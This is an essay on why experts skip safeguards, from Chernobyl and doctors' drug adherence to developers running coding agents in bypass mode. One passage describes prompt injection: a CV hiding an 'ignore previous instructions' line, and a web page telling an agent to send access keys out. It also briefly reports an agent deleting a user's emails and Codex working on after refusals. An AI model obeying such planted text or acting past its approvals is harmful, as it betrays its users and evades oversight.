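# Why experts who understand AI risks still skip safeguards in daily practice

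## What it means for an expert to skip a safeguard

People who understand a danger well often skip the precautions against it. Security engineers put off patches, and nurses silence alarms. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI safety research at Meta, lost emails to an AI agent that she had relied on to ask before acting. Psychologists have studied this behavior since the 1980s, mainly in industries such as nuclear power, rail and shipping, where a missed step can kill. Research on people who build and use AI is much more recent.

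An expert is someone whose training or job gives them working knowledge of the risk in question. A cardiologist, for example, is an expert on heart rhythms but usually not on phishing emails. A safeguard is a step, device or rule meant to prevent or limit harm, such as an alarm, a software patch, a checklist or a second person's approval. A violation is a knowing departure from a safeguard, and a workaround is an unofficial way of doing the work that omits a safeguard.

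### Errors and violations

The psychologist James Reason took up the subject after the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986. Before the accident, the operators made one serious slip, letting the reactor's power fall below the level they needed. They also switched off safety systems on purpose. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason counts the slip as an error and the switching-off as a violation. Violations are usually deliberate but not malevolent. The operators meant to depart from safe procedure, but they were trying to finish a test of a safety device, not to destroy the reactor.

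Whether an expert forgot a safeguard or chose to skip it matters to anyone trying to change the behavior, because a reminder helps someone who forgot but does much less for someone who decided against it.

Reason sorts violations by what drives them:

- **Routine** violations follow the path of least effort, as when walkers wear a muddy track across a park because the paved route is longer.
- **Optimising** violations serve some goal besides the job, as when a bored mariner steers close to an oncoming vessel to show off ship-handling.
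- **Necessary** violations happen when nobody can do the job within the rules, as when railway shunters stand between moving wagons to join couplings that are otherwise too short.

The railway case shows how a necessary violation comes about. British Rail forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But some couplings would reach only when the impact compressed the buffers, so standing between the wagons was the only immediate way to connect them. Shunters died there every year. Reason attributes such violations to rule-writers responding to each accident by prohibiting something, which leaves fewer permitted actions for a job that still requires as many as before. A necessary violation can also turn into a routine one. Workers who had no choice the first time find that the forbidden method is easier and keep using it when they do have a choice.

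Some violations are sound judgement. After the first explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988, the emergency procedure was to gather in the galley area, high in the accommodation block. That area lay in the path of a later fireball, and most of the people who followed the procedure died. A group of divers went down instead, and escaped by rope and ladder to a rescue boat. Reason calls this a correct violation, and he thinks bad rules account for at least half the problem of non-compliance. He reports that investigators in the nuclear industry could trace nearly 70 per cent of human performance problems to procedures that were wrong, unworkable, missing or out of date.

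Whether skipping a safeguard was a bad decision depends on whether the safeguard suited the situation and whether the person judged the danger correctly, so a count of skipped safeguards doesn't measure how many decisions were bad. People can also be wrong in thinking that skipping a safeguard is justified, as the Chernobyl operators presumably were.

### Intending to comply and complying

Two reviews of research on intention suggest that persuading experts to care more about safeguards would only partly solve the problem of experts skipping them.

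Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments. Each had randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something, then compared their behaviour with a control group's. The reviewers expressed the differences in intention and behaviour as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A change in intention of 0.66 produced a change in behaviour of 0.36, a little over half as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person held a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the control group, but outdid only about 64 per cent of it in behaviour.

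Correlational studies show a similar pattern. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, cite a synthesis of 422 studies in which intentions correlated with later behaviour at 0.53, accounting for 28 per cent of the variation in what people did. They estimate that people carry out their intentions about half the time. Most of the gap comes from "inclined abstainers", people who intend to act but don't.

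Some of these people forget, so they are not violators in Reason's sense. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8 per cent of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24 per cent did when their attention was divided. Others have second thoughts at the moment of acting, or find a reason to make an exception, and those cases are closer to violations. People follow through more often when the action is easy.

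At first, practice makes a person's intention more stable and makes them more likely to act on it. Past a certain point the behaviour becomes automatic, and their intentions predict it less and less. This should worry anyone who relies on experts, since an expert may have seen the same alarm or dialog box thousands of times.

Much of this evidence is about the general public and covers matters such as exercise, diet and medication. It does not show how large the gap is for a pharmacist or a programmer at work, where rules and colleagues may narrow it and deadlines may widen it.

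Reason reports a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform in which four factors accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in rule violations. They were the worker's own estimate of how likely they were to break the rules, the opportunity to work another way, the worker's sense of competence, and the quality of planning before the job. A rival model based on supervision and punishment accounted for only 20 per cent, and adding it to the first model raised the total to just 67. The 64 per cent is high for this kind of research, which may be partly because the first factor is the workers' forecast of their own conduct. Even so, the planning and opportunity factors concern the job as well as the worker's attitude.

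### When a safeguard pays its user

Reason describes the choice to violate as a balance sheet. On one side are benefits such as saving time, meeting a deadline or showing skill. On the other are costs such as an accident or a punishment. The benefits arrive at once, while the costs are remote and usually never come. One can put the core of this into a formula. A safeguard pays its user when

c < p × e × s × L

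where

- c is the cost of using the safeguard once,
- p is the chance of harm on that occasion without it,
- e is the share of the harm that the safeguard prevents,
- s is the share of the loss that falls on the user,
- L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and prevents 90 per cent of the harm from a mishap that happens once in 10,000 uses and takes 40 hours (144,000 seconds) to put right. The check saves an average of about 13 seconds per use (1/10,000 × 0.9 × 144,000). If the user bears the whole loss (s = 1), the check is worth making. If half the loss falls on colleagues or customers, the check saves the user only about 6.5 seconds, so the user saves time by skipping it, even though it still saves more time overall than it takes.

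Over 10,000 uses, the check takes this user about 28 hours and saves an average of 36 hours, 18 of them for the user. The user breaks even when their share of the loss, s, is 0.77, so skipping the check saves them time on average if others bear a quarter of the loss.

The result is just as sensitive to p, the chance of harm. Even a user who bears the whole loss should stop checking if the true value of p is below about 1 in 13,000. Nobody can tell that from 1 in 10,000 by personal experience, because at twenty uses per working day, even a 1 in 10,000 mishap happens only about once in two years. People therefore act on their belief about p. False alarms, uneventful experience and confidence in their own skill can all lower that belief without changing the danger.

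These numbers were chosen to put the check near the break-even point, but many real safeguards are far from it. If the loss were 4,000 hours instead of 40, the same check would save about 1,300 seconds per use and would be worthwhile even for a user who bore 1 per cent of the damage. Correctly calculated self-interest cannot explain skipping a check like that, so the person has either misjudged the risk or is acting from habit.

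The formula also has no term for the pleasure of showing off or for what friends at work will think, both of which appear on Reason's balance sheet. In a necessary violation, c is the value of the entire job, because the job can't be done without breaking the rule.

### Coding agents and their safeguards

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and also acts on a computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. If a user asks an agent to fix a bug, it may read the code, edit several files, install a package and run the tests, all with access the user has given it.

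A permission prompt is a request for a person's approval before the agent takes an action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In bypass mode, which users call YOLO mode ("you only live once"), it asks only before a few especially destructive operations. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in an intermediate "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

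A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. It is a separate safeguard from approval prompts. In OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox determines what Codex can do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask first. A user can turn off the approval prompts and keep the sandbox, or remove both with the "--yolo" flag, which OpenAI marks as not recommended. A sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), an agent with open network access could send out secret keys, while one with open file access could break out of the sandbox and gain network access. Sandboxes also take effort, because each new capability needs configuring, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

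The main attack these safeguards address is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads so that it follows the attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The attack can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's text as one stream, with no built-in boundary between them. For that reason, he thinks developers may never eliminate the problem entirely. The stakes are higher with a coding agent. Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, shows a web page containing instructions for the agent to collect access keys from the user's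 machine and send them to an outside address.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", says he gets enormous value from running agents with as few restrictions as possible. To manage the risk, he uses YOLO mode inside a sandbox, preferably on somebody else's computer. Anthropic's documentation also reserves bypass mode for isolated environments. Turning off permission prompts therefore goes against the instructions on a work laptop with live passwords, but it is the recommended use in a sealed container that holds nothing of value.

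### How researchers measure conduct

The easiest method is to ask people. Self-reports can reveal motives, which no other method does well, but they usually understate violations because people like to think well of themselves and may have avoided keeping count. Sheeran and Webb call this reluctance to monitor oneself "the ostrich problem". People can also overstate violations where skipping safeguards is a point of pride. A meetup of Claude Code users, for example, cheered when Willison told them they should always bypass permissions.

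Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of 4,000 people at an English petrochemical plant, which Reason describes, reported use of procedures reached 80 per cent for safety-critical and quality-critical jobs, but only 58 per cent of respondents said they had the procedure open in front of them as they worked. Some who reported using a procedure may have counted one they knew by heart.

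Researchers can instead watch people work, which avoids errors of memory, but people tend to behave better when someone is looking. Sheeran and Webb found that getting people to track their own progress changes their behaviour more when the results are recorded or made public, and an observer taking notes does both. Observed rates of violation are therefore likely to be too low.

Experiments can make people both more and less careful than they are in daily practice. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and included one clearly dangerous command in the permission prompts; 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which should have made them more careful. But they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving the command. It is hard to say which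 effect was larger.

Logs record what people did without relying on memory or on an observer's presence, but they rarely show what the act meant. Anthropic's logs show that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and the logs don't show whether a user read the command or pressed the key by reflex. Counting sessions in bypass mode overstates violations because it includes people working in sealed containers, while counting approvals understates them because approving without reading is recorded as compliance.

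The choice of accounts can also skew a log. Codex exports its activity records only if a team turns that feature on. When Anthropic compared harmful actions under manual approval and auto mode, it used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Anthropic was also about to make auto mode the default in place of manual approval.

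## Whether experts take more care than other people

Experts take more care than other people over some safeguards and less over others. Security specialists report using password managers more than the public does, but they also click on more links from strangers. As patients, doctors in Sweden follow official drug guidelines less often than other people of similar age, income and education.

### Doctors as patients

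Doctors who need treatment are a good test of whether knowledge makes people careful, because they have the same guidelines as other patients and their own health is usually at stake.

Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021) compared the care that doctors in the US military received as patients with the care that other military personnel received. The doctors were only slightly more likely to get high-value care, which health-policy specialists want more patients to receive, and to avoid low-value care, which the same specialists consider mostly wasted. The economists concluded that informing patients better would do little to increase high-value care or reduce low-value care. In a passage quoted by The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, they suggested that one reason may be that even patients who know nearly everything relevant still defer to the doctor treating them.

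Deference could explain why knowledge makes little difference, but not why people with more knowledge would follow guidelines less. Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, using Swedish national records covering 5.9 million people. About 149,000 had what the researchers call access to expertise, meaning they were doctors or had a doctor as a partner, parent or child.

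The study covers 63 guidelines on prescription drugs. One is to take statins after a heart attack, and another is for old people to avoid certain sleeping pills. For each guideline, the researchers identified the patients it applied to and checked what they bought from pharmacies. For example, a heart attack patient counted as following the guideline if they bought a statin between 12 and 18 months after leaving hospital. The warnings about drugs in pregnancy applied to women who had bought the drug in the two years before conceiving, and a woman counted as following the warning if she didn't buy the drug while pregnant.

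Patients without access to expertise followed the guidelines 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent for similar patients with access, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The gap was 8.4 points when the researchers counted only doctors as having access, and 1.8 points when they looked only at doctors' close relatives.

Access to expertise was associated with lower adherence to 41 of the 63 guidelines, and the difference was statistically significant for 20 of those. Adherence to the other 22 was higher among people with access to expertise, but the difference was significant for only three. The two groups had nearly the same adherence to the guideline on statins after a heart attack.

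Income and drug costs don't explain the gap. Sweden's universal health insurance keeps drug costs low, and people in better-paid occupations generally adhere more, so doctors' high incomes should have raised their adherence. Easier access to drugs doesn't explain it either. If doctors' families just took more medicine, they would follow guidelines against taking a drug less often than other people, and guidelines in favour of taking one more often. They followed both less often, by 3.4 and 2.9 points respectively.

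Laypeople could do better than doctors at following medical guidelines they have probably never read, because a layperson doesn't need to know a guideline if the treating doctor follows it. A patient who is also a doctor has the knowledge and confidence to ask for something else.

### Good judgement or neglect

Doctors may depart from a guideline because they recognise that it doesn't suit their own case. Medical guidelines are rules of thumb, and the Swedish government tracks adherence to its treatment guidelines but doesn't require it. If good judgement explained the gap, the gap should be large where the evidence for a guideline is weak and small or absent where it is strong. Finkelstein and colleagues checked this in two ways.

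The first check used Sweden's classification of drugs in pregnancy, which separates drugs that pregnant women should not take at all from drugs they should take only when clearly needed. The adherence gap was 2.3 points for the milder warning and 1.2 points for the stricter one. For guidelines about old people and about specific diagnoses, the researchers used grades from UpToDate, a reference service for clinicians. The gap was 3.7 points for recommendations with lower grades and 3.4 points for those with the highest grade, a difference that could easily be chance.

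Good judgement might therefore explain much of the gap in pregnancy, but there is little sign of it in the other comparison. Neither check is conclusive, because a guideline backed by excellent evidence can still be wrong for a particular patient, such as one who reacts badly to the drug, and pharmacy records don't show anyone's reasons.

The gap was largest for antibiotics, at 5.2 points. The antibiotic guidelines advise starting with a narrow-spectrum drug, which acts on fewer kinds of bacteria, mainly to protect public health. A doctor who gets a broader drug for a sick child may be right about what is best for the child. But most of the harm falls on other people, so the doctor can be knowingly violating the guidelines even when the medical judgement is sound.

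The study doesn't measure whether the doctors who ignored guidelines ended up healthier, and the related research it cites is mixed. Some studies find that patients do worse when practitioners depart from prescribing guidelines, but those studies cover doctors treating other people. Swedes with a health professional in the family are healthier overall, though that could have many causes besides their choice of drugs.

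The American study separates judgement from neglect less well, because doctors and other patients behaved so similarly. Some of the low-value care that doctors received may have been right for them, and some may have gone ahead because they didn't bother to question it.

*Why do they do it?* reports on focus groups with 31 primary care doctors in the Stockholm region about why they provide low-value care. Some thought the guidelines conflicted, didn't apply to their patients or didn't deserve trust. Doctors also described pressure from patients and colleagues, and a wish to do something for the patient. Despite their training, some hadn't known that a practice counted as low-value.

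### Hand hygiene

Cleaning one's hands between patients is nearly always appropriate, so good judgement is a much weaker excuse for skipping it. Researchers can also observe whether people do it.

In a study published in 1999, Didier Pittet and colleagues found that doctors at a teaching hospital in Geneva cleaned their hands less often than nurses did, despite their longer medical training. The two jobs involve different tasks and patterns of contact with patients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, but it does show that more medical education doesn't guarantee more care.

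In a second study, from 2004, Pittet's group observed doctors at work and asked about their beliefs. Doctors who saw themselves as role models for colleagues cleaned their hands more often, as did those with a favourable attitude to cleaning them after touching a patient. Doctors also cleaned their hands more often when hand rub was within easy reach and when they knew someone was watching, and less often when they were busy.

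### Security experts and the public

The best comparisons in computer security are surveys. Ion, Reeder and Consolvo (2015), in *no one can hack my mind*, surveyed 231 people with at least five years' experience in the field and 294 members of the American public. Busse, Schäfer and Smith (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the survey with 75 mostly European experts and 288 non-experts, and found that the gap between the groups was as wide as in the first survey. Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025), in a second *Replication*, surveyed 75 experts and 990 Americans.

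The table gives the share of each group that reported a practice in the first and latest surveys.

| Reported practice | Experts, 2014 | Public, 2014 | Experts, 2024 | Public, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-factor login on at least one account | 89% | 62% | 99% | 93% |
| No password manager | 27% | 76% | 9% | 44% |
| Automatic operating system updates | 39% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| Antivirus software | 63% | 85% | 33% | 73% |

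Experts are most clearly ahead of other people in using password managers, which create and store a different password for each account. Knowledge probably explains much of this difference. In 2014 only 32 per cent of the public thought password managers were effective, and one respondent preferred to memorise passwords because "no one can hack my mind". The public was also less aware of the value of software updates, which 35 per cent of experts and 2 per cent of non-experts named among the three most important things they did to stay safe.

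Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The public has nearly caught up with experts in using it on at least one account, though that is a low standard. Ortloff and colleagues suggest that easier designs and compulsory use may both have contributed.

Experts have lost most of their lead over the public in installing updates promptly. In 2014, 25 per cent of experts and 9 per cent of the public said they installed operating system updates immediately, not counting those whose updates were automatic. By 2024, 81 per cent of experts and 76 per cent of the public said they updated automatically, immediately or soon after release. Experts in the latest survey rated automatic updates as the best advice for non-technical people, yet fewer experts than members of the public had automatic updates themselves. Some experts said they waited to see whether a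 new version was stable.

The trends over the decade are less certain than the differences within each year, because the samples changed. The 2024 survey required its experts to have only one year of experience, and 48 of the 75 experts came through the researchers' personal contacts. The public sample came from a different recruitment site, and its members were older.

In 2024, experts and the public were about equally likely to follow several newer practices, including using passkeys, logging in with a fingerprint or face, and checking what permissions a phone app has.

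Experts reported less caution than the public with suspicious messages. In 2014, 38 per cent of experts said they clicked on links from people they didn't know, compared with 12 per cent of the public. In 2024, 65 per cent of experts and 82 per cent of the public said they avoided such links. Similarly, 60 per cent of experts and 77 per cent of the public said they never entered a password on a site they had reached from an email.

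Ortloff and colleagues also report that only 11 per cent of experts follow the advice not to open attachments from unknown senders, although 80 per cent call it good advice. The 11 per cent figure may understate how many follow it. The original survey asked people whether they opened *emails* from unknown senders, and if the replication kept that wording, many of the experts counted as ignoring the advice may open the email but not the attachment.

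Experts have a defence here too. Several told Ion and colleagues in interviews that they can tell when an action is safe and non-technical people can't. One recommended never opening emails from strangers, then admitted to opening them all the time, "but I tell my mother not to." A security researcher may also have to read messages from strangers as part of the job.

The surveys can't show whether this confidence is justified, because they don't record what the experts clicked on or what happened afterwards. It probably is justified for antivirus software, since modern operating systems include protection that once required a separate product. Only 23 per cent of experts in 2024 rated antivirus software as very good advice, so their low use of it is poor evidence of neglect.

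In 2014, 82 per cent of experts said they often checked that a website used an encrypted connection, compared with 36 per cent of the public. People have to repeat this precaution, so the finding does not fit the explanation that experts do better at precautions they can set up once, such as a password manager, and worse at those that demand restraint every time. The results on links and passwords do fit that explanation.

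All these figures are self-reported, and experts know which answers will make them look good. Most of the experts in the first survey also volunteered in response to a post on Google's security blog, so they may have been keener on security than their colleagues. Both biases would exaggerate experts' good habits. Experts' reports that they click on strangers' links are more believable, because they had little reason to invent a bad habit.

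### Passwords that experts reuse

Interviews give a better idea of how experts choose where to be careful. In *Expert Password Management*, Stobert and Biddle asked security researchers and practitioners how they handled their own passwords. The experts took more care with accounts they considered important, but treated the rest much as non-experts do. In Stobert and Biddle's earlier interviews with ordinary users, reported in *The Password Life Cycle* (2014), most people coped by reusing passwords and writing them down.

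Reusing passwords on unimportant accounts can be a sensible way to save effort. If someone uses the same password on two forums that hold nothing private, a thief who steals it from one gains little by getting into the other. This approach fails if the expert misjudges an account's importance, or doesn't change the password when an account becomes more valuable. Interviews can show that experts make these distinctions on purpose, but not how often they get them wrong.

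Estimates of how many experts reuse passwords depend heavily on what the survey asks. In Ion and colleagues' survey, 3 per cent of experts and 19 per cent of the public said they used the same password for all or most of their accounts. A blog post by the software company Cyclonis, *Even Security Professionals Continue to Reuse Passwords, Study Finds*, cites another company's survey in which 45 per cent of security specialists reused passwords. Someone who repeats a password only on two old forums could count as a reuser in the second survey but not in the first.

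Surveys by security companies deserve little weight in any case. Alarming results help these companies sell their products, and they often publish the headline number without the full questionnaire or an explanation of how they found respondents. The interviews had already suggested that some security staff reuse passwords. The 45 per cent figure is reasonable evidence that some do, but not of how many.

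Logs avoid some of these problems. Ion and colleagues cite a study by Yen and others that recorded encounters with malicious software in a large company. Employees with technical job titles, such as engineer, had more encounters than those with less technical titles, such as assistant. The technical employees may have taken more risks or just spent more time at their computers.

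## How AI developers and safety researchers run their own agents

Programmers who use coding agents approve nearly every command the agents propose, and many have turned off approval for at least some commands. Most can tell what a command would do to a computer, so they are experts on the damage a bad command can cause, though they may know much less about prompt injection. Company logs and two surveys from 2026 cover this group fairly well, but there is much less evidence on people who study AI risk for a living.

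### Usage records

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but, according to Anthropic, reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

The contrast suggests that people think harder about plans than about commands. But users may reject a plan only because they want a different design, while a command is usually a small step in work they have already asked for.

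Settings are more informative than approval rates, because users have to change them deliberately. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system. That figure includes both users who once told the agent to stop asking about a harmless test and users who never see a prompt. Anthropic also found that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The share of users who work this way may be lower, because heavy users start more sessions.

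Users can also write allow-rules, lines in a settings file that let the agent run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so an agent that can run Python without asking can also delete files through a Python script. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent in practice.

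It is unclear whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, about 48 per cent of users have agents that can run almost anything without asking, and in the second, about 24 per cent do. Some of these users probably don't realise it, because permission to run Python looks narrow. In Reason's terms they have made an error, whereas a user who understands the rule and wants to stop the prompts has chosen something close to bypass mode.

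Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, with a median of about 45 seconds.

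The most experienced users in this study were unusual, so their behavior may not show that people relax as they gain experience. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026. A user would need about five sessions a day to reach 750 in that time. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted fewer approval prompts from their first week. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users discovering a setting they would always have preferred.

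The same study covers agents that other companies and developers build on Anthropic's models. A person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each step less practical. A language model classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

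Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most of what people approve without reading can therefore be undone, but at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions a day would still take about four irreversible ones.

### What developers say they check

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers how closely they look at their coding agents' actions before approving them. The researchers recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, and most of the rest had come in suspiciously fast. The typical respondent had used coding agents for a year, and 79 per cent used Claude Code.

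Developers in the survey reported how often they approved each of seven types of agent request without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21 per cent answered "often" or "very often", as did 36 per cent for using the internet or outside tools. The table gives the share of various groups who often approved at least one type this way.

| Group | Often approved at least one type without close review |
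| --- | --- |
| All respondents | 64% (130 of 203) |
| Carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 61% (64 of 105) |
| Carefully review less of the code | 67% (65 of 97) |
| Aware of an incident or concerning practice | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Aware of none | 43% (20 of 46) |

These percentages count any developer who approves web lookups without reading them, even one who reads every deletion request, so they overstate how many developers are careless about everything. Wu and colleagues also accept that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

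Developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly any stricter about actions than other developers, and the difference between 61 and 67 per cent could easily be chance. A code reviewer looks at finished text and can return to it later, whereas someone approving an action has to predict its effect, often in the middle of other work. That effect may also leave no trace in the code. A command can send a secret key to an attacker even if the program the agent was writing is flawless.

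Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review. These included reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't compensate with closer review or more safeguards. The study paired 11 development activities with the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 pairs, developers who granted more autonomy in the activity also approved the action without close review more often. The study also paired the activities with ten safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access, and found no reliable association between autonomy and use of the safeguard in any of the 110 pairs.

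Agents' autonomy also depended more on the developer than on the activity. Consistent differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities accounted for only 2.1 per cent, even though the activities ranged from writing documentation to security work. About 70 per cent of the variation followed neither pattern, so developers do adjust to circumstances in ways the survey didn't capture.

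### Awareness and lax approval

Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey knew about the risks and worried about them. Sixty-eight per cent were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets, and 62 per cent said the same about unsafe commands. Seventy-three per cent knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or concerning practice, involving agents.

Among developers who knew of one, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who didn't. The first group's odds of doing so were about three times as high (odds ratio 3.02, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 6.38).

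Similarly, the 65 respondents who developed safety-critical systems reported skipping close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Failures in their software could cause physical, medical or operational harm.

None of this shows that awareness makes people careless. The most obvious alternative explanation is that people who use agents constantly both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used agents and how they were recruited, which reduced the odds ratio only slightly, to 2.76. But this adjustment wouldn't fully account for differences in the number of prompts, because two developers can both use an agent every day while one sees five prompts and the other sees two hundred.

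Causation could also run the other way. Developers who approve actions loosely may run into more problems and so become aware of them. For example, one concerning practice the survey described was an agent writing passwords directly into code, which developers can find in their own projects.

Skipping safeguards may also be sensible in some cases. A developer who has studied how incidents happen may have a better idea of which requests are harmless. Safety-critical teams may have more checks later, before code reaches a machine that could hurt someone. The survey can't test either explanation, because it included no question about whether the approved actions turned out to be safe.

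The measurements add further doubt. Some people choose high ratings or tick many boxes whatever the question, which would make awareness and lax approval seem related. Excluding the 12 respondents who gave the same answer for all seven types didn't change the result, but that removes only the most obvious cases. The survey also didn't ask about allow-rules. A developer who has pre-approved almost everything sees few prompts, and could truthfully report seldom approving one without reading it.

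Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that hearing about incidents makes developers much more careful at approval prompts. If it did, some other difference between the groups would have to outweigh that effect by enough to produce a threefold gap in the opposite direction. An experiment could test this by telling a random half of a group of developers about real incidents and then logging what everyone approved.

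Developers who worried more were more likely to take certain privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details before giving the agent a task. But Wu and colleagues found no reliable association in 80 comparisons between specific concerns and specific safeguards.

### Reading, skimming and approving by default

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people handle permission prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of them working in Sweden, and then surveyed 115 others about the patterns they found. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default.

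In the same survey, 70 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions. That is difficult to do without reading the requests carefully, so at least some respondents probably overstated their care in one of the two answers. The lower figure, for reading the requests, is more believable because it refers to a specific act.

Thirty-four per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said the agent kept asking for similar things and "after that, I stopped caring". Another described approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

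Many practitioners check agents' requests selectively. Seventy-seven per cent said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete files or to raise its own privileges, and 64 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. Sixty-two per cent would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56 per cent would never give it administrator rights.

Some people said they look mainly at the file a request names, and others at the command or title. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it should catch an agent that openly asks to delete a disk. It works less well when the dangerous part of a request is hard to see, and an attacker using prompt injection has a strong reason to make a harmful command look routine.

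Users can't always tell whether an agent has complied with a refusal. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents often try another approach after a refusal, which is useful when that approach is harmless.

The same person said that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious, although one might infer the opposite from Wu and colleagues' comparison. An association across a group can hold even when some of its members are affected differently.

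Both surveys relied on volunteers, and people with strong views about agents are probably more likely to volunteer. The surveys' percentages can't be compared directly, because Salerno and colleagues asked how people usually respond to a request, while Wu and colleagues asked about particular types of action. Both surveys found that many developers who could read an agent's requests often don't.

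### Specialists in AI risk

There appears to be no survey of how AI safety researchers set up their own agents. The closest is probably Anthropic's (2025) survey of a broader group, 132 of its engineers and researchers, on the broader question of how AI was changing their work.

The autonomy study found that the average number of times Anthropic's staff stepped in during a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have stepped in less because there was less to correct, rather than because they became less careful.

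The rest of the evidence on specialists consists of individual cases, which can show how a specialist comes to skip a precaution but not how many specialists do so.

#### Simon Willison

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", told a meetup of Claude Code users in October 2025 that a sandbox was the only credible protection. Three months later, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) said that many people, including himself, were running agents "practically as root". Root is the administrator account on many computers, with full access to the system.

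At the Pragmatic Summit in February, Willison said that he mostly runs Claude Code in bypass mode directly on his Mac because it is so good and so convenient, even though he calls himself "the world's foremost expert on why you shouldn't do that" (Willison, 2026, *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit*).

Bypass mode is more convenient than the default mode, in which, Willison told the meetup, a user has to pay constant attention and approve something every few steps. In bypass mode, he asked an agent to get a new text-recognition model working on unfamiliar hardware, and it finished in 40 minutes with three more instructions from him. That job ran inside a container, a common type of sandbox, so he could leave the agent alone without giving it free access to his computer. The benefits of bypass mode therefore don't explain why he also uses it outside a sandbox.

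On the Mac, he takes the partial precaution of avoiding feeding the agent instructions from code he doesn't trust. In his own analysis, an attacker can steal data when an agent can access private information, read untrusted text and send messages out. His precaution reduces the agent's exposure to untrusted text, but the agent could still come across hidden instructions in a web page or a software package. He called the practice "still very risky" and said he needed to get out of the habit.

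He knows the danger and doesn't believe it has passed. In January he predicted a disaster in coding-agent security within a year. He is close to what Sheeran and Webb call an inclined abstainer, a person who means to take a precaution and doesn't. His explanation is that each time he runs an agent this way and his computer is unharmed, he thinks "oh, it's fine".

His forecasts deserve some scepticism as well. By his own account, every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and as of January 2026 it hadn't happened. The danger may have been smaller than he thought, which would make his conduct more reasonable than his warnings implied, but he would have seen the same result if he had just been lucky.

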